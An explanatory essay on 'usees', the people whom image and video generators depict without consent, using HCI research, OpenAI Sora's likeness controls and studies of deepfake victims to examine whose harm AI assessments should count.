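# Usees in AI harm assessment: people depicted by image and video generators without their consent

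## What a usee is, and how usees differ from users and affected third parties

A usee is a person on whom someone else directly uses a technology without that person's consent, and often without their knowledge. The word comes from Eric Baumer's *Usees* (2015), a paper at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. It predates today's image and video generators but fits a situation that has become common with them. Someone types a request or uploads a photograph, and the generator produces a picture of a real person who took no part. That person may have no account with the company that runs the generator and may never learn that the picture exists.

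The word "usee" matters for harm assessment, which means any structured attempt to find and measure the harm a system does, such as a benchmark, an audit, an impact assessment, or red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). People who design these assessments have to decide whose harm to look for. The user comes to mind first, and the depicted person, meaning the real person shown in a generated image or video, is easier to miss.

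### The user and the non-user

Human-computer interaction (HCI) is the study of how people interact with computers and how to design computers for them. Its original definition, from a 1992 curriculum, covers the design, evaluation and implementation of "interactive computing systems for human use". In *Post-Userism* (2017), which argues that design should represent people in roles other than user, Baumer and Jed Brubaker point out that this definition makes a human using a computer the main interaction of interest, and perhaps the only one. They use a software engineering standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to define a user as any person or group that operates software for a particular purpose and "benefits from a system during its utilization". They take the quotation from the first page of *Usees*.

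A user operates the product and benefits from it. For a generator, the user is the person who writes the prompt or uploads the photo.

HCI researchers had noticed before 2015 that a focus on users leaves people out, though they were first concerned with people who don't use technology. In *Beyond The User* (2009), Christine Satchell and Paul Dourish wrote that the field had always taken some interest in non-users but had mostly regarded them as potential users. They wanted to study non-use for its own sake and described six forms of it: lagging adoption, active resistance, disenchantment, disenfranchisement, displacement and disinterest. Displacement makes it unclear who counts as a user. Where a village has only one telephone, its owner may relay messages for everyone else, so neighbours can communicate by telephone without operating it themselves.

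Satchell and Dourish mostly discuss whether people adopt a technology, but one of their examples involves people on whom others use it. They mention a study of paroled sex offenders whom the authorities track by GPS, and note how much attention these parolees pay to their own visibility. They include the example in their discussion of active resistance because both the parolees and people who refuse a technology reveal something about privacy, although the parolees are not refusing a technology themselves.

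A workshop on non-use at CHI 2014, with 22 participants, came closer to naming the problem. *On the Importance and Implications of Studying Technology Non-Use* (Baumer, Burrell and colleagues, 2015), a magazine article by the organisers, describes the discussion. Participants doubted that people divide cleanly into users and non-users. One had studied how wearers of Google Glass, spectacles with a camera, negotiate with the people around them over when to use it. Another asked whether cows milked by machines on industrial dairy farms could be seen as users. The organisers concluded that if non-use can be involuntary, researchers must also consider "non-volitional use".

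### Girls Around Me

The workshop case that most resembles a generated picture was Girls Around Me, a mobile app that combined data from Foursquare, where people shared their location, with data from Facebook. It showed its user the women nearby, with their full names, relationship status and photos. Users could also choose to see men. Baumer and colleagues asked whether the people displayed were users or non-users, and left the question open.

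A woman whose profile comes up on a stranger's phone is not a user of the app under the ISO definition, because she neither operates it nor benefits from it. She is probably a user of Foursquare and Facebook, since her data came from there, but those are other products. By using them, she agreed to let some people know which bar she was in, but nobody asked her about appearing in a catalogue of nearby women. Similarly, someone who posts a holiday photo has not agreed to whatever a stranger's software later does with it.

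"Non-user" is accurate but too broad to be of much use. The glossary entry *Non-user* (Sweidan and Ejercito, 2022) defines a non-user as an individual who does not use a given product or system. That covers the woman displayed in Girls Around Me, but also a farmer two hundred miles away who has never heard of the app and whom it will never display. The entry's distinction between voluntary and involuntary non-use doesn't help much either. The involuntary non-users it describes lack a connection or the necessary skills, or a company or state has cut off their access. They are all outside a system they might want to use, whereas the woman already appears in one and might want to be removed.

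### What makes someone a usee

The term is Baumer's alone. The workshop article does not contain it. Baumer and Brubaker cite *Usees* twice, once for the ISO definition and once for relationships that fall outside "use", but do not adopt the term in their own argument.

*What do you expect?* (Twomey, Foley and colleagues, 2025) adopts Baumer's concept of usees and summarises it as "stakeholders who are non-consenting, unaware and directly targeted by technology". The journal version (2026) keeps this wording. The paper studied public statements by eight women and one non-binary person, all celebrities who had been depicted in non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII), which means generated sexual or nude depictions of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent.

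"Unaware" is the weakest of the three conditions. The nine celebrities had all found out, since they made statements about it. The condition can apply at the moment someone uses the technology on a person, but it can't require that person to stay unaware, because a woman would then stop being a usee when she came across the video.

Other researchers have used the word without requiring that usees be unaware. Pierce, Weizenegger and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Adjacent Actor Privacy*, a design study of smart home cameras, apply it to a nanny, child or Airbnb guest whom the camera's owner deliberately watches, and their example does not require the nanny to be unaware of the camera. In one of their scenarios, a cat owner tells the pet sitter exactly where his four indoor cameras are and how to close them. They still list the sitter as a surveilled subject, a role for which they suggest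 "usee" as another name. Usees are often unaware, which makes their position worse, but the definition does not require it.

Targeting is harder to define. Pierce and colleagues base it on the owner's intention, so a passer-by whom the camera records by accident is a bystander, but a neighbour on whom the owner spies is more than that. Twomey and colleagues write of people "directly targeted by technology", which could include cases like Girls Around Me. That app shows a man every woman in range before he picks anyone out, so its makers did the targeting in advance, when they chose what it would display. Targeting by either the owner or the makers seems to be enough. A rough test is whether the use would still work without the person. A doorbell owner loses nothing if the passer-by is missing from the recording, whereas Girls Around Me could not work without the women it displays.

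### Neighbouring terms

"Bystander" is the closest term to "usee", but researchers disagree about how broadly it applies. In the narrow sense, a bystander is someone whom a technology captures or affects incidentally because they happen to be near it. *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes* (Saqib, He and colleagues, 2025), a review of 63 papers, uses a wider definition that covers people whose data a device collects even though they may have no say in how it is set up. This definition does not depend on the owner's intention, so the review counts victims of domestic abuse whose partners spy on them as well as dinner guests and passing strangers. Nor does the definition require a lack of consent or awareness. The review treats these as complaints that bystanders have, and lists 16 papers under lack of consent and 28 under lack of awareness.

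That breadth suits a survey of a whole literature, but it is a drawback for someone trying to protect people, because the people covered need different protections. Blurring strangers' faces may help a passer-by, but it does nothing for a nanny whose employer bought the camera to watch her.

Two more candidates come from research on training data. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), an audit of a very large collection of images and captions from the web, names eleven roles along the path from a photo online to a working AI model. One is the data subject, the individual whom the data is about, such as the person whose face is in an image. Anyone who has posted a selfie is a data subject, so the role doesn't imply targeting or a lack of consent or awareness. Another is the model subject, a term taken from Khan and Hanna for the person about whom a model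 makes decisions, possibly with consequences for that person's life. The paper's example is a job applicant whose application goes through an automated screen. This involves targeting of a kind, since each decision concerns one person, but the applicant submitted the application and may know that software will read it.

Neither role fits the woman in a generated video, because the generator makes no decision about her and her photos may never have been in its training data. None of the eleven roles covers a person whose picture a user makes with the model.

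Value sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s onward, separates direct stakeholders, who interact with a system, from indirect stakeholders, who do not but are still affected by it. Indirect stakeholders are a much larger category than usees. They include both usees who never use the system and affected third parties, which here means anyone else who is affected by a system's use without being its target.

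| Term | Requires targeting? | Requires lack of consent? | Requires lack of awareness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usee | Yes | Yes | No, though Twomey and colleagues include it |
| Bystander, as Pierce and colleagues use it | No; deliberate surveillance ends the role | No | No |
| Bystander, as Saqib and colleagues use it | No, but it does not rule targeting out | No; a frequent complaint | No; a frequent complaint |
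| Data subject | No | No | No |
| Model subject | In effect, since the decision is about one person | No | No |
| Indirect stakeholder | No | No | No |

HCI's existing term "indirect stakeholder" is too broad to replace "usee" because it covers both the person depicted in a video and the people who watch it and believe it, who need different things. It makes sense to ask the depicted person's permission before anyone makes the video, but not to ask viewers for permission to deceive them. Assessing the two harms also requires different evidence. An assessor can tell from a generator's output whether it shows an identifiable person, whereas harm to viewers depends on where the video goes and what people take it for.

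A better objection comes from the workshop itself, where the discussion leaned towards accounts "less categorical and more fluid in nature" than fixed types of people. In an example from Pierce and colleagues, the owner of a home camera becomes a surveilled subject when a spouse with access to the same system uses it to spy on them. It helps to treat "usee" as what Baumer and Brubaker, borrowing from the humanities, call a subject position, a role that a person occupies relative to a technology. The same person can then be a user in one use of a technology and a usee in another.

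### How a generator comes to depict a real person

An image generator is a model trained on a vast number of captioned pictures. In the most common design, developers add random noise to a training picture and adjust the model until it can predict that noise, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's prompt. Many video generators work in much the same way on a sequence of frames.

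The training material contains real faces. Hong and colleagues note that the makers of Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen disclosed training on parts of LAION-5B, a collection of five billion image-text pairs from the web. Its successor, CommonPool, has 12.8 billion pairs. CommonPool's curators ran a face detector over the images so that the download script could blur the faces, but Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed at least 100 million images of real faces. Anyone who downloads the collection can also turn the blurring off.

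The simplest way to generate a picture of a particular person is to type their name. If enough training pictures had that name in their captions, the model associates it with a face, and a request for that person at a petrol station produces a recognisable likeness of them there. This works for very famous people, but badly or not at all for someone with only a handful of captioned photos online. The picture is normally new, but Hong and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers typed original training captions into Stable Diffusion and Imagen and got back images almost identical to the training examples.

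A single ordinary photo can be enough for a user to depict a private individual as easily as a film star. The generator takes the person's likeness (the features, such as face, body or voice, by which others recognise them) from the uploaded photo, so the person need not appear in the training data. It can redraw only part of the photo, place the face in a different scene, or animate the picture. It fills in whatever the photo does not show, using patterns learned from pictures of other people.

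Face-swapping is an older, related practice. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (2026) traces the word "deepfake" to the name of a Reddit user who in 2017 put celebrities' faces on the bodies of actors in pornographic films. Such a video depicts two real people, one by face and the other by body.

The remaining route is a person-specific model, which is a generator, or an add-on to one, trained to reproduce one identifiable person. The maker collects photos of that person, often a couple of dozen or fewer, and continues training an existing generator on them until a chosen code word produces the person's face. An add-on of this kind is a small file that other people can load alongside the general generator. Anyone who has the file can then make as many pictures of the person as they like from text, without needing a photo or knowing the person's real name.

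### Six people around one generator

Suppose a man uploads a photo of a woman he works with, asks a generator for a video of her doing something she never did, and sends it around the office. He is the user, since he operates the generator and gets what he wanted from it. If he had uploaded a photo of himself, he would also be the person depicted, but not a usee, because he agreed to it. He could still become a usee the next day if a colleague uploaded his photo without his consent.

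The woman in the photo is the clearest example of a usee. The video has no point without her, and nobody asked for her consent. If she had consented, she would be only a depicted person. Her consent would cover only the use she agreed to, however, so agreeing to appear in a birthday video would not cover a different kind of video. The friend at the edge of the same photo, whom the generator also animates, is a less clear case. The man had no interest in the friend, which makes the friend a bystander by the standard of Pierce and colleagues. Yet the video shows the friend as a recognisable person making movements they never made, and someone who saw only the video could not tell which of the two the man was interested in.

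People in the training data are data subjects. Most of them neither consented to the training nor know about it, and the available remedies are weak. Hong and colleagues note that opting out is little use to people who don't know they are in a dataset. They describe someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and wanted them removed; one of the dataset's creators replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. Unlike usees, data subjects are not targeted, and removing one face from five billion pictures will not change how the generator behaves. The wrong done to them is therefore different from the wrong done to usees, though not necessarily small.

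Such a data subject can become a usee in two ways. A user may type the name of a person the model has learned to depict, or somebody may build a person-specific model, in which case the targeting happens during training, before any image is generated. It is unclear what to call a person whose training photo the model reproduces almost exactly when the user wasn't trying to depict anyone in particular.

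The performer whose body is reused is harder to classify. Suppose the man had swapped his colleague's face into an existing film. The performer in it consented only to the film. Several things count against calling her a target: he may not know her name, another scene might have served him equally well, and most viewers would no longer recognise her without her face. But he chose that particular footage and ran the software over her body frame by frame without asking her. Her body is also part of her likeness, so people who know her may well recognise it. On balance she seems to be a usee. When a generator creates the body from scratch, there is usually no single performer to identify, and the people in its training pictures are again data subjects.

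A co-worker who receives the video and believes it is an affected third party. He now holds a false belief about a colleague, but the generator did not use his likeness. Fraud complicates this distinction. If someone fakes a video of a finance director to make a particular clerk transfer money, the clerk is non-consenting, unaware and directly targeted, and so fits Twomey and colleagues' description of a usee. One answer is to separate the use of the generator to fake the director's likeness from the use of the finished video to deceive the clerk. The director is then the usee of the generator, and the clerk is the victim of a fraud committed with its output. This separation is defensible when someone makes the video first and sends it later, but it is much harder to maintain when software alters a face during a live call, because making the fake and showing it are one act.

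A content moderator who opens the video after a complaint is an affected third party if it distresses her, because she knows what she is looking at, she took the job, and nobody aimed the video at her. She is also a user of the reviewing software. If her employer has her write prompts to test the generator's filters, she is a user of the generator while she does so. If a video in her queue shows her own face, she is a usee.

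## The person in the photograph: Baumer and Brubaker's example and Sora's likeness controls

The woman in the office video is in a similar position to someone Baumer and Brubaker described in 2017, before such videos were easy to make. In their example, a photographer posts a picture on social media that shows another person. That person may want to comment on it, remove the tag that links it to their name, ask the photographer to take it down, or post a picture of their own in response. The site offers these options only to account holders, so someone who has no account, and perhaps doesn't want one, can do none of this.

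Baumer and Brubaker think designers in HCI usually "user-ify" people before giving them serious consideration, which means treating them as users so that the design has a place for them. Early HCI researchers studied one person at one terminal and measured speed and errors. Later researchers turned to groups of colleagues in workplaces, and later still to leisure, friendship and culture. Their idea of a human being became much richer, but they continued to study people as users of technology.

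User-ifying often helps people. Baumer and Brubaker mention shared office calendars, which succeeded once each member of a group had a personal reason to use them. Thinking about particular users also pushes designers to be specific. The approach works less well when a person's main interest in a product is staying out of it.

### Four levels and five qualities

Baumer and Brubaker distinguish four levels at which people can be represented, in order to find where a design stops accounting for someone. The systems level is the inner workings of the software, including its variables, database tables, accounts and log-ins. The interface level is what people see and can act on. The design process level covers the personas, scenarios and lists of stakeholders that designers work with. The ideological level is the way a field talks about people, most visibly when its members write "user" to mean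 "person".

Problems arise when these levels don't match. The designers of a photo-sharing site may well have thought about people without accounts, and the screen shows their faces. But the database has no entry for them, so a request to untag them has no record to apply to.

Baumer and Brubaker name five qualities that a person's position may have when the concept of the user doesn't fit. Absence matters most for usees. It occurs when a technology affects someone who isn't represented in the design process or in the software. One of their examples is Latanya Sweeney's finding that searches for stereotypically African-American names were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. The advertiser is a user, as is an employer who looks up a job applicant, but the applicant is not, even though the search is about them. Someone whose name a stranger types into an image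 generator is in much the same position.

The other qualities are indirection, where one person operates a system on behalf of another; transience, where someone returns repeatedly but the system keeps no lasting record of them; multiplicity, where one person occupies several positions; and hybridity, where people and software act together as one party, as on a customer service line.

Baumer and Brubaker propose to remedy absence by representing the missing positions as alternatives to the user. Designers might write a scenario about a person who never touches the product, or borrow from speculative design, in which people invent products to raise questions about them. This representation can stay in the design process without becoming a database record or a button, so designers can in principle protect people without knowing who they are.

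Baumer and Brubaker write that post-userism "does not necessarily help solve existing problems", though it helps designers frame a problem more fully. They call their list of qualities incomplete, and they think some mismatches between levels have no solution and designers should leave some others alone. A designer can use the framework to discover that a product does not account for the woman in the picture, but has to look elsewhere to work out what its makers owe her.

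### How people enrolled in Sora

OpenAI faced a version of the photo-sharing problem with Sora, an app for making and sharing short generated videos. It launched the app by invitation only in the United States and Canada on 30 September 2025, along with Sora 2, the model that produced the videos and their sound. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, a law journal article, reports that the app was downloaded a million times in less than five days.

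Much of the app's appeal came from a feature, which OpenAI first called "cameo" and later "characters", that let users put a real person into a generated scene with that person's face and voice. OpenAI had been more cautious with the first Sora in December 2024, when only a small group of early testers could upload likenesses, according to OpenAI's *Sora is here*.

To enrol, a person made one short video and audio recording in the app. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Sora 2 is here*, says the recording was used to verify the person's identity and capture their likeness. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who enrolled himself, writes that people had to read out a sequence of numbers. That makes it harder to enrol somebody else with an old clip of them.

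The enrolled person then decided who could use the likeness. OpenAI's *Characters*, a page explaining the feature, lists four settings: only me, people I approve, mutual followers, and everyone. A person could withdraw permission at any time. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that people could see every video containing their character, including other users' unpublished drafts, and could delete or report any of them. Nobody could download a draft with someone's character in it. Published videos carried a watermark, but subscribers to the most expensive plan could download videos showing only themselves without one.

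An enrolled person therefore had far more control than the person in Baumer and Brubaker's photograph, even if the person in the photograph had an account. Untagging a photo leaves it online, and people normally can't see a photographer's unpublished shots of them.

### People who had not enrolled

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the model, describes several protections for everyone else. The company restricted uploads of images showing a photorealistic person and allowed no video uploads. It did not support text prompts for videos of public figures, and it said it blocked videos of real people who had not enrolled. Its usage policies also forbade using someone else's likeness without permission.

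A filter on uploaded photos only has to detect that a picture shows a realistic human being. It does not have to identify the person, so it protects a farmer who has never heard of Sora as well as it protects an actor. A filter on public figures is more demanding because the software has to recognise a name or a face, and somebody has to decide beforehand who is well known enough to include.

That filter let through videos of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, which users generated without his permission during the invitation-only launch. TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails* reports that Cranston told his union, SAG-AFTRA, which later said that OpenAI had apologised. In a joint statement with Cranston, the union and several talent agencies in October 2025, OpenAI promised to strengthen its filters and answer complaints quickly. It also said that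 all individuals would have the right to determine "how and whether they can be simulated" (quoted in Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections*).

Futurism reported that other people besides Cranston had found their faces in Sora videos without having opted in. The advocacy group Public Citizen called the opt-in system "easily bypassed and unreliable". These reports show that the protections failed, but they don't give a failure rate, and a private person whom the filters protected would have had no reason to notice. Unlike most people, Cranston could call on a union and some of the largest talent agencies in Hollywood.

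OpenAI later relaxed the restriction on photos. By 23 March 2026, when it published *Creating with Sora safely*, users could make videos from photos of family and friends after attesting that the people pictured consented. OpenAI said it applied stricter limits to these videos than to videos of enrolled characters, and still stricter ones if a photo included children or anyone who looked young.

The stricter limits may have prevented some of the worst videos, but they did not establish that the person in the photo had consented. The attestation came from the user. OpenAI had already told users in *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) not to edit images of real people without their explicit consent, so the attestation mainly asked them to confirm that they were following an existing rule. OpenAI described no step at which the person in the photo confirmed anything or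 learned of the video. It promised to let people see other users' drafts only if the videos contained their character, so even a woman who had enrolled might not have found out that a colleague had uploaded her photo.

### Sora at the four levels

Baumer and Brubaker's levels make it easier to compare a woman who enrolled in Sora with a woman who had never heard of it.

| Level | Woman who enrolled | Woman who had never heard of Sora |
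|---|---|---|
| Systems | An account, a recording of her face and voice, a permission setting, and a link between her character and the videos that include it | No record of her own; general filters on photos and prompts, and perhaps a blocklist entry if she is famous |
| Interface | A permission menu, a view of other people's drafts, and ways to delete and report videos | Nothing that she would see; by March 2026, a question about her consent that the uploader answers |
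| Design process | One of the friends for whom OpenAI designed the app | A possible victim of "nonconsensual use of likeness", a risk that OpenAI named and asked testers to probe |
| Ideology | The "you" who is in control | Someone whom other people's conduct might harm |

Before launch, OpenAI considered people like the woman who had never heard of Sora. It named the misuse of people's likenesses as a risk and built filters against it, which is roughly what Baumer and Brubaker recommend for absence. By their standard, she did not need an account, because someone represented in the design process need not also be represented in the software.

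That is enough as long as the filters work. When they fail, she needs something she can use in the interface, and OpenAI offered her very little. The system card describes reporting as something people do in the app, and OpenAI's safety posts discuss complaints under the heading "User control and recourse". At launch the app was available only by invitation, on iPhones, in two countries, so most of the world's population could not have enrolled even to protect themselves. Videos made in the app still spread across other social media.

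OpenAI's public statements fit this pattern. Its launch announcement told readers that they were "in control of your likeness end-to-end", but this could only have been true of readers who enrolled. The *Characters* page has the heading "You own your likeness", but people had to open an account to manage their likeness in Sora. eWeek's *OpenAI Brings Character Cameos to Sora* describes how, from October 2025, users could also turn pets, plush toys and drawings into reusable characters, each with its own name and handle. Sora's systems could therefore hold a record for a user's pet but none for a person who had never enrolled.

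Better tools for people without accounts are possible, though some would be dangerous. OpenAI had internal search tools that, by its own account, could trace a video back to Sora with high accuracy. They would have helped a woman only if she had already found the video of herself. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *Generative AI companies respond to allegations of prioritising profits* reproduces civil society campaigners' criticism that ordinary people had no practical way to detect misuse of their likeness across the open web. A public face search would help them, but it would also help stalkers. A safer measure would be a complaint form that requires no account and accepts a copy of the offending video, though the person would still have to find the video first.

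### Does enrolment turn usees into users?

Only enrolled people could see drafts and delete videos. In terms of remedies, then, enrolment turned some usees into users and left everyone else as they were, but this description is misleading in other respects.

Most of the people who enrolled had probably never been usees of Sora before enrolling. At launch the app blocked users from animating photos of people who had not enrolled, and a private person's name alone would rarely have produced their face. Enrolling gave Sora a private person's face and voice, which created much of the exposure that the permission settings then limited.

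Enrolling did not make a woman the user of every video in which she appeared. If a friend writes a prompt that puts her on a surfboard, the friend is the user of the generator. She can still become a usee if the video goes beyond what she agreed to, whether or not she has an account.

The launch restrictions also gave some protection to people who stayed out, without asking them to do anything. Only this kind of protection can work in advance for someone who has never heard of a product. OpenAI weakened the part of the design that had served these people best when it began to accept photos on the user's word.

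### Consent to appear and consent to a particular video

Agreeing to appear in generated videos is different from agreeing to appear in a particular one. Sora's permission settings mostly dealt with the first kind of consent. They determined who, if anyone, could use a person's likeness, but whoever wrote the prompt decided what happened in the video.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, let everyone on the app use his likeness. PetaPixel's *People Are Making AI Videos of Sam Altman Stealing Content* (2025) reported that within two days of the launch, users were making videos in which he stole other people's content and GPUs, the chips that run AI models. Altman had promoted the app with his own face and had reason to expect some mockery.

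The journalist Katie Notopoulos chose the same setting and found that a stranger had made a video in which she appeared pregnant, as she describes in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. The stranger's profile consisted entirely of videos of women with large pregnant bellies, which she recognised as fetish content. In a letter that November, Public Citizen (2025) gave further examples of fetish videos of women who had opted in. The videos contained no nudity, so a nudity filter would not have caught them.

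Notopoulos was a usee of that video, although one could argue that she consented by selecting "everyone", since the app did what the setting described. People who open their likeness to strangers agree to appear in strangers' videos, presumably of the sort that fills the app's feed. It is a stretch to treat that as agreeing to be sexual material for one of those strangers. The man had also aimed the video at her in particular, or at least at women like her.

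At first, 9to5Mac noted, people who allowed the use of their likeness had almost no control over what others did with it, and users could make a person appear to express political views opposite to that person's own. On 5 October 2025, five days after the launch, Bill Peebles, who led Sora at OpenAI, announced that people could give the app written instructions restricting the use of their likeness. The examples on the *Characters* page include a ban on violent or political content and a request that the person always wear a felt hat. OpenAI later added an optional strict mode, which applied to users the enrolled person did not follow. It limited changes to the person's appearance, avoided embarrassing situations and kept traits such as gender presentation and religion broadly consistent.

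Written instructions can only forbid uses that a person has thought of, and few people who enrolled would have thought to write "no pregnancy". Strict mode was an improvement because it did not depend on the enrolled person's imagination, but the software still had to recognise an unwelcome scene. Willison doubted that any classifier could do this for fetish content, given how many fetishes there are. A video of a pregnant woman is usually innocuous. This one was objectionable because of the collection it belonged to, which a filter that checks one video at a time cannot detect.

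Requiring the person depicted to approve each video would come closer to full consent. Axios' *OpenAI's Sora app lets friends swap AI video cameos* (2025) reported at the launch that the app notified people when someone used their cameo, and that they could approve the use or delete the video. OpenAI's own documents describe the ability to review and delete videos, but no requirement that the maker wait for approval. Deletion can come too late. By the time Notopoulos found the video, the man who wanted it had already watched it. Requiring approval first would prevent this, but it would slow the app and send people a steady stream of requests, some of them offensive to read.

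### Opt-in, opt-out and the dead

OpenAI chose an opt-in rule for living people, so nobody may depict a person until that person agrees. It began with an opt-out rule for copyrighted characters, which let users depict a character until its owner objected. eWeek's *OpenAI's Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reported that OpenAI would not accept a blanket refusal for all of a studio's works, and that owners would have to report particular violations. After complaints, Altman announced within days that rights holders would be able to opt in instead.

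Creative industries object that an opt-out rule puts the work on the wrong party. The objection is stronger for usees because they may never have heard of Sora, let alone the video, while a film studio knows the app exists and can pay people to watch for its characters. An opt-in rule protects people who do nothing, provided that the company enforces it.

Whether a rule is opt-in also depends on who gives the consent. In 2026, Sora nominally required consent for photo uploads, but the user supplied it. The person in the photo could object only after learning of the video, as under an opt-out rule.

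Dead people can't opt in, and Sora's launch filters evidently did not treat them like living public figures, because users were soon making videos of Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy, Kurt Cobain and Malcolm X. According to WYSU's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025), an NPR report, fake videos of Martin Luther King Jr. showed him saying racist things, robbing a grocery store and speeding away from the police. On 16 October 2025, after a complaint from King's estate, OpenAI announced it was pausing videos of him.

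CP24's *OpenAI's Sora bans Martin Luther King Jr. deepfakes after his family complained* (2025) quotes a statement in which OpenAI explained why it had paused depictions of King. OpenAI wrote that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that public figures and their families should ultimately control how others use their likeness. Under its opt-out rule, estates and authorised representatives could ask OpenAI to exclude someone. Other historical figures remained available after the pause.

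Baumer and Brubaker would call this indirection, since an estate acts for somebody who cannot. They cite a more developed arrangement at Facebook, where nobody can log in to a dead person's memorial profile but a "legacy contact" manages it from another account. Brubaker's research informed that feature, and in a talk at the University of Washington, Brubaker argued that technologists confuse a person's identity with their user account, which obscures who controls it over time. The dead people in Sora's videos had no account or legacy contact, so their representatives had to discover the videos and approach the company.

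An opt-out rule makes more sense for the dead than for the living. Most people who died centuries ago have nobody left to speak for them, so an opt-in rule would permanently keep them out of films, lessons and satire. The case for opt-out is weaker when someone died recently, because people who knew them are still alive. Zelda Williams, the daughter of the actor Robin Williams, wrote on Instagram, "Please, just stop sending me AI videos of my dad". She was an affected third party rather than a usee, though people were deliberately sending her the videos. A sensible compromise would require the family's permission for some decades after a death and allow depictions by default after that. It would still not settle cases where the dead person has no close family or the relatives disagree.

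### What enrolment has in its favour

Despite these problems, enrolment gives better evidence of consent than the attestation OpenAI introduced later, which records only the uploader's claim to have permission. An enrolment recording shows that a particular person was in front of a phone, read out the numbers and chose a setting. If that person later disputes a video, the company should be able to check whether the maker had permission at the time.

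Sora connected each video to the characters in it, so a person who withdrew consent could stop new videos and find the existing ones. Enrolled people could also see other users' drafts that showed them. This was especially valuable because they could discover a video before its maker had shared it with anyone, whereas someone who makes a fake picture on their own computer can keep it secret from the person it shows.

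Scientific American noted that Altman planned to earn revenue from cameos and suggested that people might one day set terms and a price for the use of their likeness, much as photographers do with a stock photo library. This could give some control back to people whose images have been used without permission. It would also give people who need the money a reason to accept videos they would otherwise refuse.

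To get all these advantages, people had to give a recording of their face and voice to the company whose product created the risk. That was reasonable for people who wanted to appear in their friends' videos, but it was a strange thing to ask of someone who only wanted to stay out of everyone's videos.

Withdrawal also applied only within the app, because deleting a video from Sora did not delete copies that people had already downloaded or posted elsewhere. Watermarks were supposed to make those copies recognisable, but 9to5Mac reported within days of the launch that some users had found ways to remove the watermarks.

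The controls lasted less than seven months. OpenAI announced the end of Sora on 24 March 2026, one day after it published its rules for photos of family and friends. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) attributed the decision to a shortage of computing power and a wish to focus on fewer products. Sam Gregory directs Witness, a nonprofit that works against deceptive AI. In an article excerpted in the Business and Human Rights Centre's *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, he complained that things seemed to change for business reasons and not because of real harm.

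The Sora app and website closed on 26 April 2026. In *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, OpenAI said that the API, which let other developers' software use the model, would end on 24 September and that the company would permanently delete the data associated with people's use of Sora. For people who enrolled, the deletion should remove the recordings of their faces and voices from OpenAI's systems. They also lose the page where they could look up who had made videos of them, though any copies that strangers saved remain.

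## Celebrities in sexual deepfakes, and whether people who never find out are harmed

People who enrolled in Sora could look up the videos that other users had made of them. Someone whose face a stranger puts into a pornographic film has no similar way to check. She may find out by accident, from a friend or from the man who made it, or she may never find out. It is hard to say whether a person who never finds out is harmed, and the answer affects how many people assessors have to look for.

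### Nine celebrities who found out

Twomey and colleagues studied public statements by nine celebrities depicted in sexual deepfakes to learn how the celebrities described being targeted and how they dealt with the obstacles they met when seeking recourse.

The method was critical discursive psychology, which Margaret Wetherell, Nigel Edley and other social psychologists developed in the 1990s. Its practitioners study what speakers are doing when they describe something in a particular way. They look for a culture's stock phrases and storylines about a subject, and for how speakers position themselves and others. If an actress says she never posed for a video, for example, she is stating a fact but also defending herself against a suspicion, and an analyst would ask why she expects her audience to have it. The method suits public statements, which people compose with an audience in mind,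 but it can't measure how distressed the speakers were.

The nine described the harm of being targeted without their consent and the distress of learning about the videos. Other people had often watched the videos before the nine found out.

The streamer QTCinderella made a public statement of this kind. According to Screenshot's *Thinking about deepfake porn and the case of streamer QTCinderella’s exploitation*, another streamer, Atrioc, had uploaded a video in which his computer screen showed that he had downloaded a deepfake. In a livestream, QTCinderella told viewers that this was "what it looks like to see yourself naked against your will" and cursed the people who were sending her pictures of herself from the website. If Atrioc's video had not shown the download, she might have found out much later, or not at all.

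Twomey and colleagues found that blame and attempts to silence them hindered celebrities who campaigned or sought recourse. The paper takes its title from one such remark, "What do you expect? You're part of the internet", which blames the target for being visible. The celebrities also faced an industry behind the abuse, so dealing with one anonymous maker would not have been enough.

The researchers argue that false beliefs help this abuse continue, and that future interventions should challenge them. In the doctoral thesis *Socially (de)constructing deepfakes*, Twomey (2025) took up that suggestion with a questionnaire measuring how far people accept myths about deepfake abuse and an intervention meant to reduce offending.

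A sample of nine celebrities can't show how common these experiences are, and the nine differ from most usees in ways that affect what they said. They all knew about the videos and chose to speak publicly, so the study leaves out people who never found out and people who found out but kept quiet. The nine also had an audience, and probably had easier access to lawyers and journalists than most people. Twomey and colleagues narrowed "celebrities" to "western celebrities" in the title of the journal version, which fairly describes the study's reach.

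### Fifteen women in Bangladesh

Speaking out can make matters worse for a woman without an audience. For *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women*, Sultana, Saha and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 women aged 18 to 45, including students, professionals and homemakers. They did not recruit the women as victims, though some had been, so much of the paper describes what women expect would happen to them.

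One interviewee, referred to as Riya, was a 23-year-old university student who was active in several student organisations. Some of her peers circulated sexually explicit images with her face edited in. She was pressured to resign from every organisation she belonged to, and her mother told her to give up her studies and leave campus. Riya wanted legal help but did not think the police could identify the people responsible. She also feared that a complaint would attract media attention and provoke retaliation.

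Another participant said that the police look at a woman who reports a fake video as if it were her fault, and may ask why she put her photos on social media. The title of Twomey and colleagues' paper contains nearly the same reproach. But a celebrity can answer it in front of her followers, whereas many of the women Sultana and colleagues interviewed thought silence was safer than reporting. One said she would not know how to begin explaining such a video to her parents, because the subject was taboo.

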